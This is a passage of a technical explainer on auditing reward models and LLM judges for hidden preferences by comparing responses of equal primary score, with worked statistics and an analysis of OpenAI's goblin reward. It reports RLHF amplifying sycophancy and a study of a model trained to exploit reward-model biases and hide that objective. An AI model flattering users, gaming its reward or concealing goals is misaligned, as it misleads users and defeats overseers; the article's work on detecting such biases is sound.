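# Testing reward models and automated graders for hidden preferences by holding the primary score fixed

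## What a hidden preference in a grader is

During much of a large language model's training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a grader rates them, and the training algorithm makes the highly rated ones more likely in future. The grader is usually automated because people cannot read millions of responses. It may give higher marks to long answers, bold text, agreement with the user's opinions or a particular word, although nobody asked for this. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that the company had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality but that also favoured responses that mentioned goblins.

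A tendency of this kind is called a hidden preference, and the feature the grader favours is called the trait. "Hidden" means only that no instruction or scoring guide states the preference. To find one, auditors compare responses with and without the trait that are equally good by a separate measure, the primary score, and check whether the grader still scores them differently. Comparing the grader's average scores for the two groups is not enough, because responses with the trait may be better.

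### How graders arrive at a score

The best-known kind of grader is the reward model, which comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and train a reward model on those preferences. Finally, the language model produces new responses, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher ratings.

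A reward model is usually a modified language model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how developers take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. This number, $r(x, y)$, is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

The people who made the choices never supplied any numbers, only verdicts of the form "A is better than B". The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

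$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning the comparison, a one-point lead gives it 73%, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the algorithm computes the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response has a much higher reward, and grows as the rejected response's reward rises above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

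The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the training loss. A reward of 4 for a geometry proof therefore can't be compared with a reward of 3 for a poem, and an auditor does better to compare responses to the same prompt. The difference in reward between two such responses gives the predicted probability that people would prefer one to the other. If a reward model adds half a point for bold text, it predicts that people would choose the bold version of an otherwise equal pair about 62% of the time.

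Reducing quality to a single number also lets unwanted traits affect the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model that it compresses every dimension of quality, such as safety and helpfulness, into one scale. The guide attributes the drift towards length to the fact that longer responses carry more information, which makes them more likely to include what the annotator was looking for. We can't tell from the recorded choice whether the annotator wanted the information or the length. A reward model that counts words may fit the training data nearly as well as one that tracks the information.

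Developers also use LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to score a response, say from 1 to 10, or to choose the better of two. Lambert classes them as a variant of reward modelling called "generative reward modeling". An LLM judge needs no preference data for the task, and its preferences come from its earlier training and the wording of the prompt.

A rubric grader is an LLM judge with more detailed instructions. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, a rubric typically contains a set of criteria (such as correctness, structure and aesthetics), a plain-language description of each, and a scheme for awarding points. Written criteria let an auditor inspect part of the standard, but they don't determine how the judge will apply it. For example, the judge may in practice treat "well structured" as "contains a bulleted list", and an auditor can find that out only by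 looking at the scores.

### Why a small preference matters

A half-point preference would matter little in a grader used only to rank models. It matters more in training, because the algorithm searches for whatever scores well and small preferences add up. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this effect mathematically, using the tendency of language models to endorse a user's false beliefs as its example.

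The usual objective in RLHF is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows how a preference grows.

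Suppose that 10% of a model's responses to a prompt have some trait, and that their rewards are distributed exactly like those of the other responses except for a bonus of half a point. The formula multiplies the odds of the trait by $e^{\beta/2}$. With the same half-point bonus, the share of responses with the trait rises to about 15% at $\beta = 1$, 45% at $\beta = 4$, and 94% at $\beta = 10$.

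The same thing happens without any training when a developer uses best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the extreme case, all the responses to a prompt are equally good and the grader scores them identically, apart from a tiny bonus for the trait. The procedure then returns a response with the trait whenever at least one of the $N$ responses has it. With $N = 16$ and the trait again in 10% of responses, this happens 81% of the time. The size of the bonus doesn't matter here, because it only has to break ties.

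The mathematics of Shapira and colleagues adds two qualifications. First, the shift in a trait's frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its frequency in the starting model, so optimisation can barely amplify a trait that the model hardly ever produces. Second, under strong optimisation the average bonus no longer reliably predicts whether the trait will spread. A few responses with the trait and an extremely high reward can outweigh many ordinary ones, so the trait can spread even if the grader scores it lower on average.

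### Why the raw gap misleads

Responses that have a trait can score higher or lower on average than responses that lack it because of other features correlated with the trait. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem with what it calls the naive method, which is to label each response as having the trait or lacking it and subtract one group's mean score from the other's. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a reward model responds to positive or negative sentiment, and uses a dataset in which very negative texts also tend to have typos and sloppy formatting. The difference in means then mixes the effect of sentiment with the effects of typos and formatting, and it can be large even if the reward model is completely insensitive to sentiment. Collecting more data does not help, because the correlation is in the population from which the responses come.

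Quality is the most important thing that can correlate with a trait. Suppose the trait is explanatory comments in code, and 80% of commented programming answers pass their tests but only 40% of uncommented ones do. A grader gives 7 points to any answer that passes and 3 to any that fails, whether or not it has comments. Commented answers still average 6.2 points and uncommented ones 4.6, a raw gap of 1.6 points, even though the grader has no hidden preference for comments.

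If the grader deducts half a point for comments, the raw gap falls to 1.1. Because the gap is still positive, an auditor could easily conclude that the grader favors comments, even though it gives commented code a lower score at any given level of correctness.

The raw gap still helps predict how training will change a trait's frequency. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common for a given prompt exactly when responses with it have a higher mean reward than responses without it, whatever the reason for the difference. In the programming example, training would produce more comments even under the grader that slightly penalises them, because comments accompany working code. A developer who sees a trait spread during training therefore cannot conclude that the grader favours it for its own sake.

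### The definition

A hidden preference is the difference between the mean grader score of responses with the trait and the mean grader score of responses without it, at the same primary score, averaged over primary scores. In symbols:

$$\Delta = \sum_s w(s)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid T=1,\, S=s] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[G \mid T=0,\, S=s]\Big).$$

$G$ is the score that the audited grader gives a response. $T$ is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it does not. $S$ is the primary score, and $s$ is one of its possible values, such as "passed" or "failed". $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid \cdot\,]$ is the mean of the quantity before the bar among responses that meet the conditions after it. The weights $w(s)$ add up to one; a common choice is the share of all sampled responses with primary score $s$. The grader favours the trait if $\Delta$ is positive and penalises it if $\Delta$ is negative.

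The relation to the raw gap is exact. If the weights are the shares of each primary score among responses with the trait, then

$$\text{raw gap} = \Delta + \sum_s \big(P(s \mid T=1) - P(s \mid T=0)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid T=0,\, S=s].$$

$P(s \mid T=1)$ is the proportion of responses with the trait that have primary score $s$, and $P(s \mid T=0)$ is the proportion among responses without it. The added term is the score difference that the difference in quality alone would produce. For the programming answers, it is $0.4 \times 7 - 0.4 \times 3 = 1.6$ points in both versions of the example. The remainder is the hidden preference, which is zero in one version and minus half a point in the other.

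The choice of weights matters when the grader treats the trait differently at different levels of quality. Suppose an LLM judge gives an extra point for a confident tone when the answer is wrong and no extra point when it is right. Weighting each primary score by its share of the sample gives $\Delta = 0.1$ if 90% of the answers are right and $\Delta = 0.5$ if half are. Preferences of opposite sign at different primary scores can cancel in the average, so an audit is more informative if it also reports the difference at each score. If all or none of the responses at a primary score have the trait, the difference can't be computed there, and the sum has to omit that score.

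Auditors normally also hold the task fixed by taking the difference within each prompt and then averaging over prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give such a definition in an appendix to *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*: for each prompt, the mean reward of responses with an attribute minus the mean reward of those without it. This definition doesn't hold a primary score fixed, so differences in quality between the two groups still affect the result. They did not use it in their experiments because responses with a given attribute may be too rare to sample in sufficient numbers. Reber and colleagues aim to estimate a stricter quantity, the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in score from switching the trait on while keeping everything else about the response the same. The formula for $\Delta$ holds only the primary score constant, and the quality of an audit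 depends heavily on what that score measures.

Some LLM judges choose between two responses instead of scoring them. For these, the auditor pairs responses with equal primary scores and measures the fraction of pairs in which the judge picks the response with the trait. The neutral value is then one half instead of zero.

### What can serve as the primary score

In mathematics and some other fields, the auditor can score a response by checking whether it reaches the known result or whether a proof checker accepts its proof. This score doesn't depend on anyone's taste in prose, but it is coarse. Two solutions with the correct final number score the same even if one reasons clearly and the other gets there by luck, so a grader that prefers the clear one will appear to prefer whatever trait goes with clarity.

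For code, the number of tests passed serves the same purpose and can take more than two values. It reflects only the behaviour that the tests exercise, so it doesn't measure readability, speed on large inputs (unless a test measures it) or faults in untested cases. A program that handles only the tested inputs can get full marks.

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so the natural primary score is a human rating. Raters can respond to tone, relevance and tact, which no test suite measures, but they may also like to hear their opinions confirmed. If they do, a flattering response can get the same rating with less substance. A reward model that has faithfully learned these raters' taste will show no hidden preference for flattery when the auditor holds their ratings fixed, because the audit detects only where the grader departs from the raters. Shapira and colleagues make the corresponding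 point about training. When raters favour responses that affirm their stance, the reward that developers learn from them favours those responses too.

A gold judge is a more trusted judge, human or model, whose ratings stand in for true quality. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of costly human judgement to examine a much smaller reward model. They expected the choice to matter little as long as the judge was capable and well aligned, and they printed example pairs for readers to check. A model judge can rate every response in a large sample, which human raters rarely can. But it may share preferences with the grader, particularly if the two models were trained on similar data, and comparing their ratings won't reveal those preferences. The same problem arises when human raters share the grader's preferences.

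Finally, a developer may have several reward signals and treat the main one as the primary score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training in which weighted signals from various sources together determine a response's rating. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened the influence of a "primary reward signal" that had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. An auditor with access to both signals could take responses that the main signal rates equally and test whether the thumbs signal scores the agreeable ones higher. This requires no new labels, but it measures bias only relative to the main signal, so it would miss any bias toward agreement in the main signal itself.

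All these scores can contain errors, and errors in the primary score distort the estimate differently from errors in the others. Even an error-free score leaves out part of what makes a response good, and the more it leaves out, the more often a legitimate reason for a higher grade will look like a hidden preference.

### Dependence and undesirable bias

$\Delta$ measures whether the grader's score depends on the trait when the primary score is equal. Scoring data cannot determine whether it should. For example, a grader of medical answers may favour those that advise seeing a doctor over others that are equally accurate. Its developers might consider this a defect, or they might have intended it.

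Wang and colleagues count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model favours it and the gold judge chooses responses with it less than half the time. Extra spaces between words met both conditions for one leading reward model on questions about politics, and users would be unlikely to object to calling that a bias. Other cases are less clear. For example, the same model favoured lists when users asked for a how-to guide, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. This preference may only reflect that lists are a good way to set out instructions.

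One of the 17 candidate biases in the final test concerns users who want a conspiracy theory confirmed. The response suggests that they speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. This candidate remained after a manual check for attributes that people would not find undesirable, but reasonable people could defend the suggestion. A judge's dislike of it is evidence about the judge's standard, and someone still has to decide whether that standard is right.

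A panel of human raters can set the standard a grader is judged against, or the developer can write it down in advance. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy, so a reward that favours flattery between equally correct answers is a fault by OpenAI's own standard. There is less room for argument when answers can be checked. If the reward is supposed to track correctness alone, as with a proof checker or unit tests, Shapira and colleagues regard any bias towards agreement as a failure to specify the reward properly. When a reward model is trained on human choices, they trace the bias to the people who made those choices, and the developer has to decide which of those people's preferences to keep.

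Auditing a grader also differs from auditing a trained model. An auditor can submit any response to a grader and read off the score, as many times as necessary. A trained model may have learned a goal that it does not disclose when asked, so the auditor has to infer the goal from the model's behaviour, training data or internal workings. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly, and to conceal that objective. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective.

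## Matching responses sampled for the same task

Matching estimates $\Delta$ by comparing each response that has the trait with another response to the same task that lacks it but has the same primary score. The method comes from fields such as medicine and economics, where researchers often can't assign people to a treatment at random and instead compare treated and untreated people who are otherwise alike. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines matching broadly as any method that aims to give the two groups similar background characteristics. In an audit, the responses correspond to the people and the trait to the treatment.

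Researchers have also matched documents, for example by topic, as *Matching with Text Data* (2018) describes. Someone who studies newspaper articles has to measure each article's topic before matching on it. An auditor of a grader can skip this step, because a language model can answer the same prompt hundreds of times and all of its answers will be about the same topic.

### The procedure

The auditor first chooses a set of tasks and samples many responses to each, preferably from the model that the grader will help to train. Rarer traits require more samples. If 1% of responses have the trait, the chance of finding at least one such response is only 15% with 16 samples, but 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a small language model attempt each grade-school maths problem in a set 100 times, then checked the answers. They then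 produced their long answers by rewriting. An auditor using matching would instead search the 100 attempts at each problem for correct solutions that happened to be long and others that happened to be short.

The next step is to label each response for the trait. For many traits a word search is enough. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) finds refusals in a reward model's training data with a regular expression, a search pattern that can match several wordings. Other traits call for a count. For answers to maths problems, *Whether or Where?* (2026) records the number of characters and of equation markers, whether the answer contains a box for the final result, and whether a program can extract that result. To divide responses into two groups by a count, the auditor needs a cut-off. The auditor might label answers above 300 words as long and those below 200 as short, and leave out those in between.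 Flattery and confidence have no reliable vocabulary, so the auditor needs a classifier, usually another language model, to label them.

Labelling errors tend to hide a preference. OpenAI searched a model's training data for creatures that the model mentioned too often, and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were verbal tics but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Suppose a grader gives an extra 0.5 points for creature metaphors, and only one in five responses with the word "frog" contains such a metaphor. An audit that labelled responses by searching for "frog" would find a gap of about 0.1 points rather than 0.5.

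The auditor then attaches a primary score to every response and forms the matched pairs before looking at the grader's scores. Stuart recommends this order for all matching studies because it prevents researchers from choosing the matches that give the result they want. It also lets the auditor try several ways of matching and keep the one that makes the two groups most alike.

Finally, the auditor subtracts the grader's scores within each pair, averages the differences within each task, and averages the results over tasks:

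$$d_t = \frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t}\big(G^{+}_{tj} - G^{-}_{tj}\big), \qquad \hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t.$$

Task $t$ has $m_t$ matched pairs, and $n$ is the number of tasks with at least one pair. In pair $j$, $G^{+}_{tj}$ is the grader's score for the response with the trait and $G^{-}_{tj}$ is its score for the response without it. This version gives every task the same weight. Averaging over all pairs at once would give more weight to tasks with more pairs.

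Both responses in a pair have to come from the same task because a grader can give higher scores on some tasks than on others. Suppose a reward model gives 6 points to every correct proof and 2 points to every correct arithmetic answer, regardless of length. If there are equally many of each, and 80% of the proofs but only 20% of the arithmetic answers are long, then correct long answers average 5.2 points and correct short ones 2.8. An auditor who matched on correctness but not on task would report a 2.4-point preference for long answers, even though length has no effect on the scores.

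Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that such differences in level contain some information about quality. They used six reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. When they first subtracted each prompt's average reward, estimated from separate responses, the human helpfulness ratings of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. However, an auditor who pools prompts can't separate this information about quality from the effect of the trait.

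### A worked example

Suppose a model has answered one maths problem 200 times, with 100 long answers and 100 short ones. The auditor wants to know whether the grader favours long answers. The primary score is whether the answer is correct.

| | Long answers | Grader's mean | Short answers | Grader's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 8.5 | 40 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 30 | 4.5 | 60 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
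| All | 100 | 7.3 | 100 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

The mean for all long answers is $0.7 \times 8.5 + 0.3 \times 4.5 = 7.3$, and the mean for all short ones is $0.4 \times 8.0 + 0.6 \times 4.0 = 5.6$, so the raw gap is 1.7 points. But the matched gap is only 0.5 points, because long answers score 0.5 points higher than short ones both among correct answers and among wrong answers.

The other 1.2 points, more than two thirds of the raw gap, come from correctness rather than a hidden preference. Long answers are correct 30 percentage points more often than short ones, and a correct short answer scores 4 points more than a wrong one, so correctness contributes $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ points.

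If each answer can belong to only one pair, the auditor can form 40 pairs of correct answers and 30 pairs of wrong ones, leaving 30 long correct answers and 30 short wrong answers unmatched. The auditor can drop these or use some answers more than once. Stuart notes that reusing untreated cases can give closer matches, but the analysis must then account for the reuse, and the estimate may depend on just a few cases.

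In this example the choice makes no difference to the expected result, because the grader favours length equally at both levels of correctness. Suppose instead that the gap were 0.8 among correct answers and 0.1 among wrong ones. The gap would then average 0.50 over the 70 pairs. Weighting each level by its share of the long answers would give $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$, which is the grader's average preference for the long answers the model writes. Weighting by the share of all 200 answers would give about 0.49. All three figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, so an audit needs to state which weights it used.

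### Exact matching, calipers and strata

The example uses exact matching, in which both members of a pair have the same primary score. *Causal models on probability spaces* (2019) defines exact paired matching as keeping only pairs whose members are identical on the matching variables and differ in whether they received the treatment. Exact matching works well when the primary score has few possible values, such as right or wrong, or the number of tests passed out of five.

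Human verdicts can serve the same purpose. *AudioJudge* (2025) tests models that listen to two spoken responses and choose the better one. To look for a preference for length, it uses pairs that human raters had called a tie and in which one transcript was at least five tokens longer (a token is a word or part of a word). All the models tended to choose the longer response (bootstrap tests, $p < 0.01$ for each). Only about 20% of the data were ties, so the test could not use most of the human judgements. A tie is also a weaker match than an identical score, because raters may have called a tie when the longer response was slightly better, and the models may have picked up on that.

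Exact matching becomes impractical as the number of matching variables grows. Stuart cites a 1947 study that began with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed on six categorical characteristics. An auditor who required responses to match exactly on correctness, readability, programming language and number of functions could easily find too few pairs as well.

Two responses rarely get exactly the same value on a continuous primary score, such as the average of many human ratings, so the auditor can accept any pair whose scores differ by no more than a set tolerance, called a caliper. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), which examines whether judges favour their own answers, treats two responses as equally good if their scores differ by at most 0.25, or one scoring step. *Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators for Average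 Treatment Effects* (2023) uses "caliper matching" to mean matching a case to every case within the tolerance, while other authors match only the nearest cases and use the tolerance to rule out poor matches.

Responses matched within a caliper can still differ in quality. Suppose a grader has no preference for length but adds 0.1 points for every point of human rating on a 100-point scale, and the auditor pairs responses whose ratings differ by up to five points. If long answers are generally better, the long answer in a pair will tend to be rated higher, perhaps by two points on average. The audit would then show a 0.2-point preference for length. Tightening the caliper to one point would limit this error to 0.1 points but would leave fewer pairs.

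*Asymptotics of Caliper Matching Estimators* shows that the bias disappears in large samples only if the caliper shrinks as the sample grows or researchers also restrict matches to the nearest cases, so sampling more responses is not enough by itself. As a rough guide, Stuart reports that a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the matching score removes 98% of the bias from a normally distributed variable when the score's variance is twice as large in the treated group as in the untreated group. She also advises researchers to check the matched groups directly. For an auditor, the simplest check is the average difference in primary score between the two members of a pair, which should be close to zero. A significance test is a poor substitute because discarding responses at random makes any difference less significant without making the groups more alike.

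Stratification (also called subclassification) sorts responses into bands of similar primary score, compares those with and without the trait inside each band, and averages the results. It uses every response in any band that contains both kinds, so it discards less data than one-to-one pairing. According to Stuart, William Cochran showed in 1968 that five bands remove at least 90% of the bias due to a single continuous variable. His variable was age, in a study of smoking and lung cancer.

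Whether removing 90% is enough depends on the size of the initial difference in quality. In the worked example, quality contributed 1.2 points to the raw gap. If the primary score had been continuous and five bands had removed 90% of that contribution, 0.12 points would remain. An auditor could tolerate this when measuring a preference of 0.5 points, but not one of 0.1 points. More bands would reduce the remainder, but each would contain fewer responses and give a noisier comparison.

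Designers of educational tests have used stratification for decades to look for unfair questions. They check whether students from two groups who have the same total score are equally likely to answer a question correctly. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) describes the standard method, the Mantel–Haenszel test, which makes a separate table of right and wrong answers for each total score and then combines the tables. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this method to an AI safety benchmark, sorting language models into three ability bands and checking whether one group of models passes an item more often than another group in the same band.

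The method suits graders that only accept or reject a response. In each band $s$, let $A_s$ and $B_s$ be the numbers of responses with the trait that the grader accepts and rejects, $C_s$ and $D_s$ the corresponding numbers without the trait, and $N_s$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}.$$

A value of 1 means that the trait makes no difference. Suppose the grader accepts 63 of 70 correct long answers, 32 of 40 correct short ones, 10 of 30 wrong long ones and 12 of 60 wrong short ones. Without bands, the odds of acceptance are 3.4 times as high for long answers as for short ones. The combined ratio is 2.1, so the grader favours length, but by less than the unadjusted ratio suggests.

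### Tasks that supply no matches

Matching requires a task to have responses both with and without the trait at the same primary score. Many tasks don't meet this condition. The model may always write a long answer to one problem and never to another, or it may write both long and short answers to a problem but get every long one right and every short one wrong. The last case is a particular problem because the trait is most likely to coincide with quality on tasks where it helps.

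A hypothetical audit covers 300 tasks. On 200 routine tasks, long and short answers are each sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the grader adds 0.2 points for length. On the 100 hard tasks, every long answer is right and every short one is wrong, and the grader adds a full point for length. The grader's preference for length averages 0.47 points over all tasks, but the matched audit measures only 0.2 because all of its pairs come from the routine tasks.

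The scores on the hard problems can't show how much the grader favors length there. If long answers score 5 points more than short ones, the grader could be giving 4 points for correctness and 1 for length, or 5 for correctness and none for length. Stuart gives a similar example from public health. If all adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, no comparison among them can separate the effects of drugs and alcohol. Regression can still produce an estimate for such tasks, but only by assuming that the grader treats correctness and length there as it does elsewhere.

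Larger samples help when exceptions exist but are rare. If one short answer in 200 to a hard problem is correct, sampling 1,000 short answers should yield about five correct ones that the auditor can match. The auditor could also draw responses from several models, since a weaker one may write long answers that are wrong. But the resulting pairs may not resemble any that the grader will receive in training.

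When tasks drop out, the result applies only to those that remain. Stuart warns that discarding treated cases may change the group to which the findings apply, and suggests describing the excluded cases by one or two simple characteristics where possible. An auditor could report that 200 of 300 tasks supplied matches, and that the model solved nearly all of those 200 between 20% and 80% of the time. This would tell readers that the audit mainly covers problems of medium difficulty and gives little evidence about the hardest.

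The same applies within a task. In the worked example, one-to-one matching drops 30 correct long answers. With a continuous score, the best long answers may score too far above every short one to be matched within any reasonable caliper. The audit would then leave out the high-scoring responses that optimisation favours and measure the grader's preference only among more ordinary ones.

### Uncertainty across tasks

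Pairs from the same task are not independent evidence. If a grader favours long answers to a particular geometry question because of something about that question, all 40 pairs from it will show a similar gap, and an auditor who treats them as 40 separate observations will be overconfident.

Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the usual standard error for a language model test assumes independent observations. Several answers to the same question violate this assumption, as do several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test with groups of questions about the same passage, accounting for the grouping increased the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

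For a matched audit, the simplest solution is to reduce each task to its average gap $d_t$ and calculate the standard error from those averages:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(d_t - \hat\Delta\big)^2}.$$

Suppose an audit has 50 tasks with 40 pairs each and finds an average gap of 0.12 points. The gaps within a task have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tasks' true average gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5. Treating the 2,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.046 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.21, which seems to show a preference. Treating each task's average gap as one observation gives an expected standard error of 0.084 and an interval from −0.04 to 0.28, so the grader may have no preference.

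Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same 50 tasks would reduce the standard error only from 0.084 to 0.072, because the variation between tasks would remain. Doubling the number of tasks, with 40 pairs in each, would reduce it to 0.059. Once each task has a reasonable number of pairs, an auditor with a limited budget should usually add more tasks rather than more pairs per task.

If the auditor prefers to give every pair equal weight, Miller's clustered standard error does the same job:

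$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(g_{it}-\bar g)(g_{jt}-\bar g)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, $N$ is the total number of pairs, $g_{it}$ is the gap in pair $i$ of task $t$, and $\bar g$ is the mean gap. The added term is large when pairs from the same task tend to deviate from the mean in the same direction. When all pairs in a task have the same gap, the task counts as a single observation.

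The auditor can also estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many artificial samples. For each sample, the auditor draws tasks at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each task together, and recalculates $\hat\Delta$. The spread of these estimates shows how much $\hat\Delta$ would vary with a different set of tasks. The Poolwise evaluation resamples prompts in this way and repeats its selection of responses within each sample. An auditor can likewise repeat the matching within each sample, so that the interval also reflects uncertainty about which responses end up in pairs.

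All these methods become less reliable when few tasks remain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals based on the central limit theorem, such as "plus or minus two standard errors", for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. One of its examples is a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. The data points in a matched audit are tasks, so an audit that starts with 500 tasks but has matches on only 60 is well below that threshold, even if it has thousands of pairs.

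### OpenAI's search for the goblin reward

The best-known comparison of this type began with users' complaints that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI launched in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. The company began to check the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for these words to be included. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

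The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found them mostly in conversations with users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. The instructions for this personality called for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but OpenAI also suspected that training was amplifying the habit.

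To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher, "with positive uplift in 76.2% of datasets". After retiring the personality in March 2026, OpenAI removed this reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data.

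OpenAI does not mention holding a primary score fixed, so the audit matched on task only. This rules out the possibility that goblins simply appear on prompts that earn high rewards, but the outputs with goblins may still have been wittier or more playful in other ways than other outputs for the same prompt. The reward was supposed to favour playfulness, so a grader that measured playfulness perfectly and ignored individual words could have produced the same result. To test for a hidden preference for the words themselves, OpenAI would have had to compare outputs that were equally playful and helpful, as judged by human raters, for example.

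This distinction may not have mattered much for OpenAI's immediate purpose of learning why mentions of goblins were spreading, since a raw gap can make a trait spread whatever its cause. It matters more when choosing a remedy. If the word itself raises the reward, a developer could correct for that and keep the rest of the signal. If the reward is higher for a style of humour that often involves goblins, removing the word might only encourage mentions of another creature.

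The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which outputs with creature words scored higher on average. It does not measure the share of pairs in which the creature output won or the size of the advantage, which OpenAI does not report. An average uplift of 0.01 points in three quarters of the datasets would give the same figure as an uplift of two points. The remaining datasets do not necessarily contradict the finding. If every dataset had the same true uplift, but each contained so few creature outputs that the uplift was only about 0.7 times its standard error, about 76% of the estimates would be positive.

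How strong the evidence is depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI does not give either. A sign test illustrates why. It asks how often a result at least this lopsided would occur if each dataset were equally likely to show a positive or a negative difference. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that there were 21 datasets, the smallest number for which a share can round to 76.2%, and that 16 of them were positive. The probability of 16 or more positive results by chance is

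$$\frac{1}{2^{21}}\sum_{k=16}^{21}\binom{21}{k} = \frac{27{,}896}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.013.$$

With 32 positive results out of 42, the same proportion, the probability would be about 0.0005. Both calculations assume that the datasets are independent, which they would not be if they shared many prompts.

They also assume that OpenAI tested only one reward. If it had compared ten independent rewards, none with any tendency to favour goblins, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one produced 16 or more positive results out of 21. However, the usage figures had already pointed to the Nerdy personality, so its reward is less likely to have stood out by luck.

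## Adjusting for the score by regression

Pairs of equally playful outputs, one with a goblin and one without, may be scarce. Regression doesn't need them. The auditor fits an equation that predicts the grader's score from the trait, the primary score and the task:

$$G_{ti} = \alpha_t + \delta\,T_{ti} + \gamma\,S_{ti} + \varepsilon_{ti}.$$

Here $G$, $T$ and $S$ mean the same as in the definition of $\Delta$, but for response $i$ to task $t$. The fixed effect $\alpha_t$ is a constant for each task that allows for the grader scoring some tasks higher than others. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the predicted change in the grader's score for each extra point of primary score, and $\varepsilon_{ti}$ is the part of the grader's score that the equation leaves unexplained. The estimated hidden preference is $\delta$, the predicted change in the grader's score when the trait appears and the task and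 primary score stay the same. The equation is usually fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

In the earlier example of 200 answers to one maths problem, the equation $4.0 + 0.5\,T + 4\,S$ reproduces the grader's four means exactly. The regression therefore gives the same 0.5-point preference for long answers as matching did, and it uses all 200 answers, including the 60 that one-to-one pairing left out.

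If the preference varies with the primary score, a single coefficient averages over the scores, with weights determined by least squares. When the equation has a separate constant for every combination of task and primary score, a group of $n$ responses with the same task and score gets a weight proportional to $n\,p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share that have the trait. A group that is half long and half short gets about five times the weight of an equally large group in which only 5% are long, and a group with no variation in length gets no weight. In the earlier variant of the example, with gaps of 0.8 and 0.1 points, the coefficient would be 0.49. An auditor who wants other weights can add the product of $T$ and $S$ to the equation, which gives a separate gap at each level of correctness, and then average the gaps with those weights.

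An LLM judge that only picks a winner gives no score to predict. In that case the auditor uses logistic regression to model the probability that the judge chooses response A over response B:

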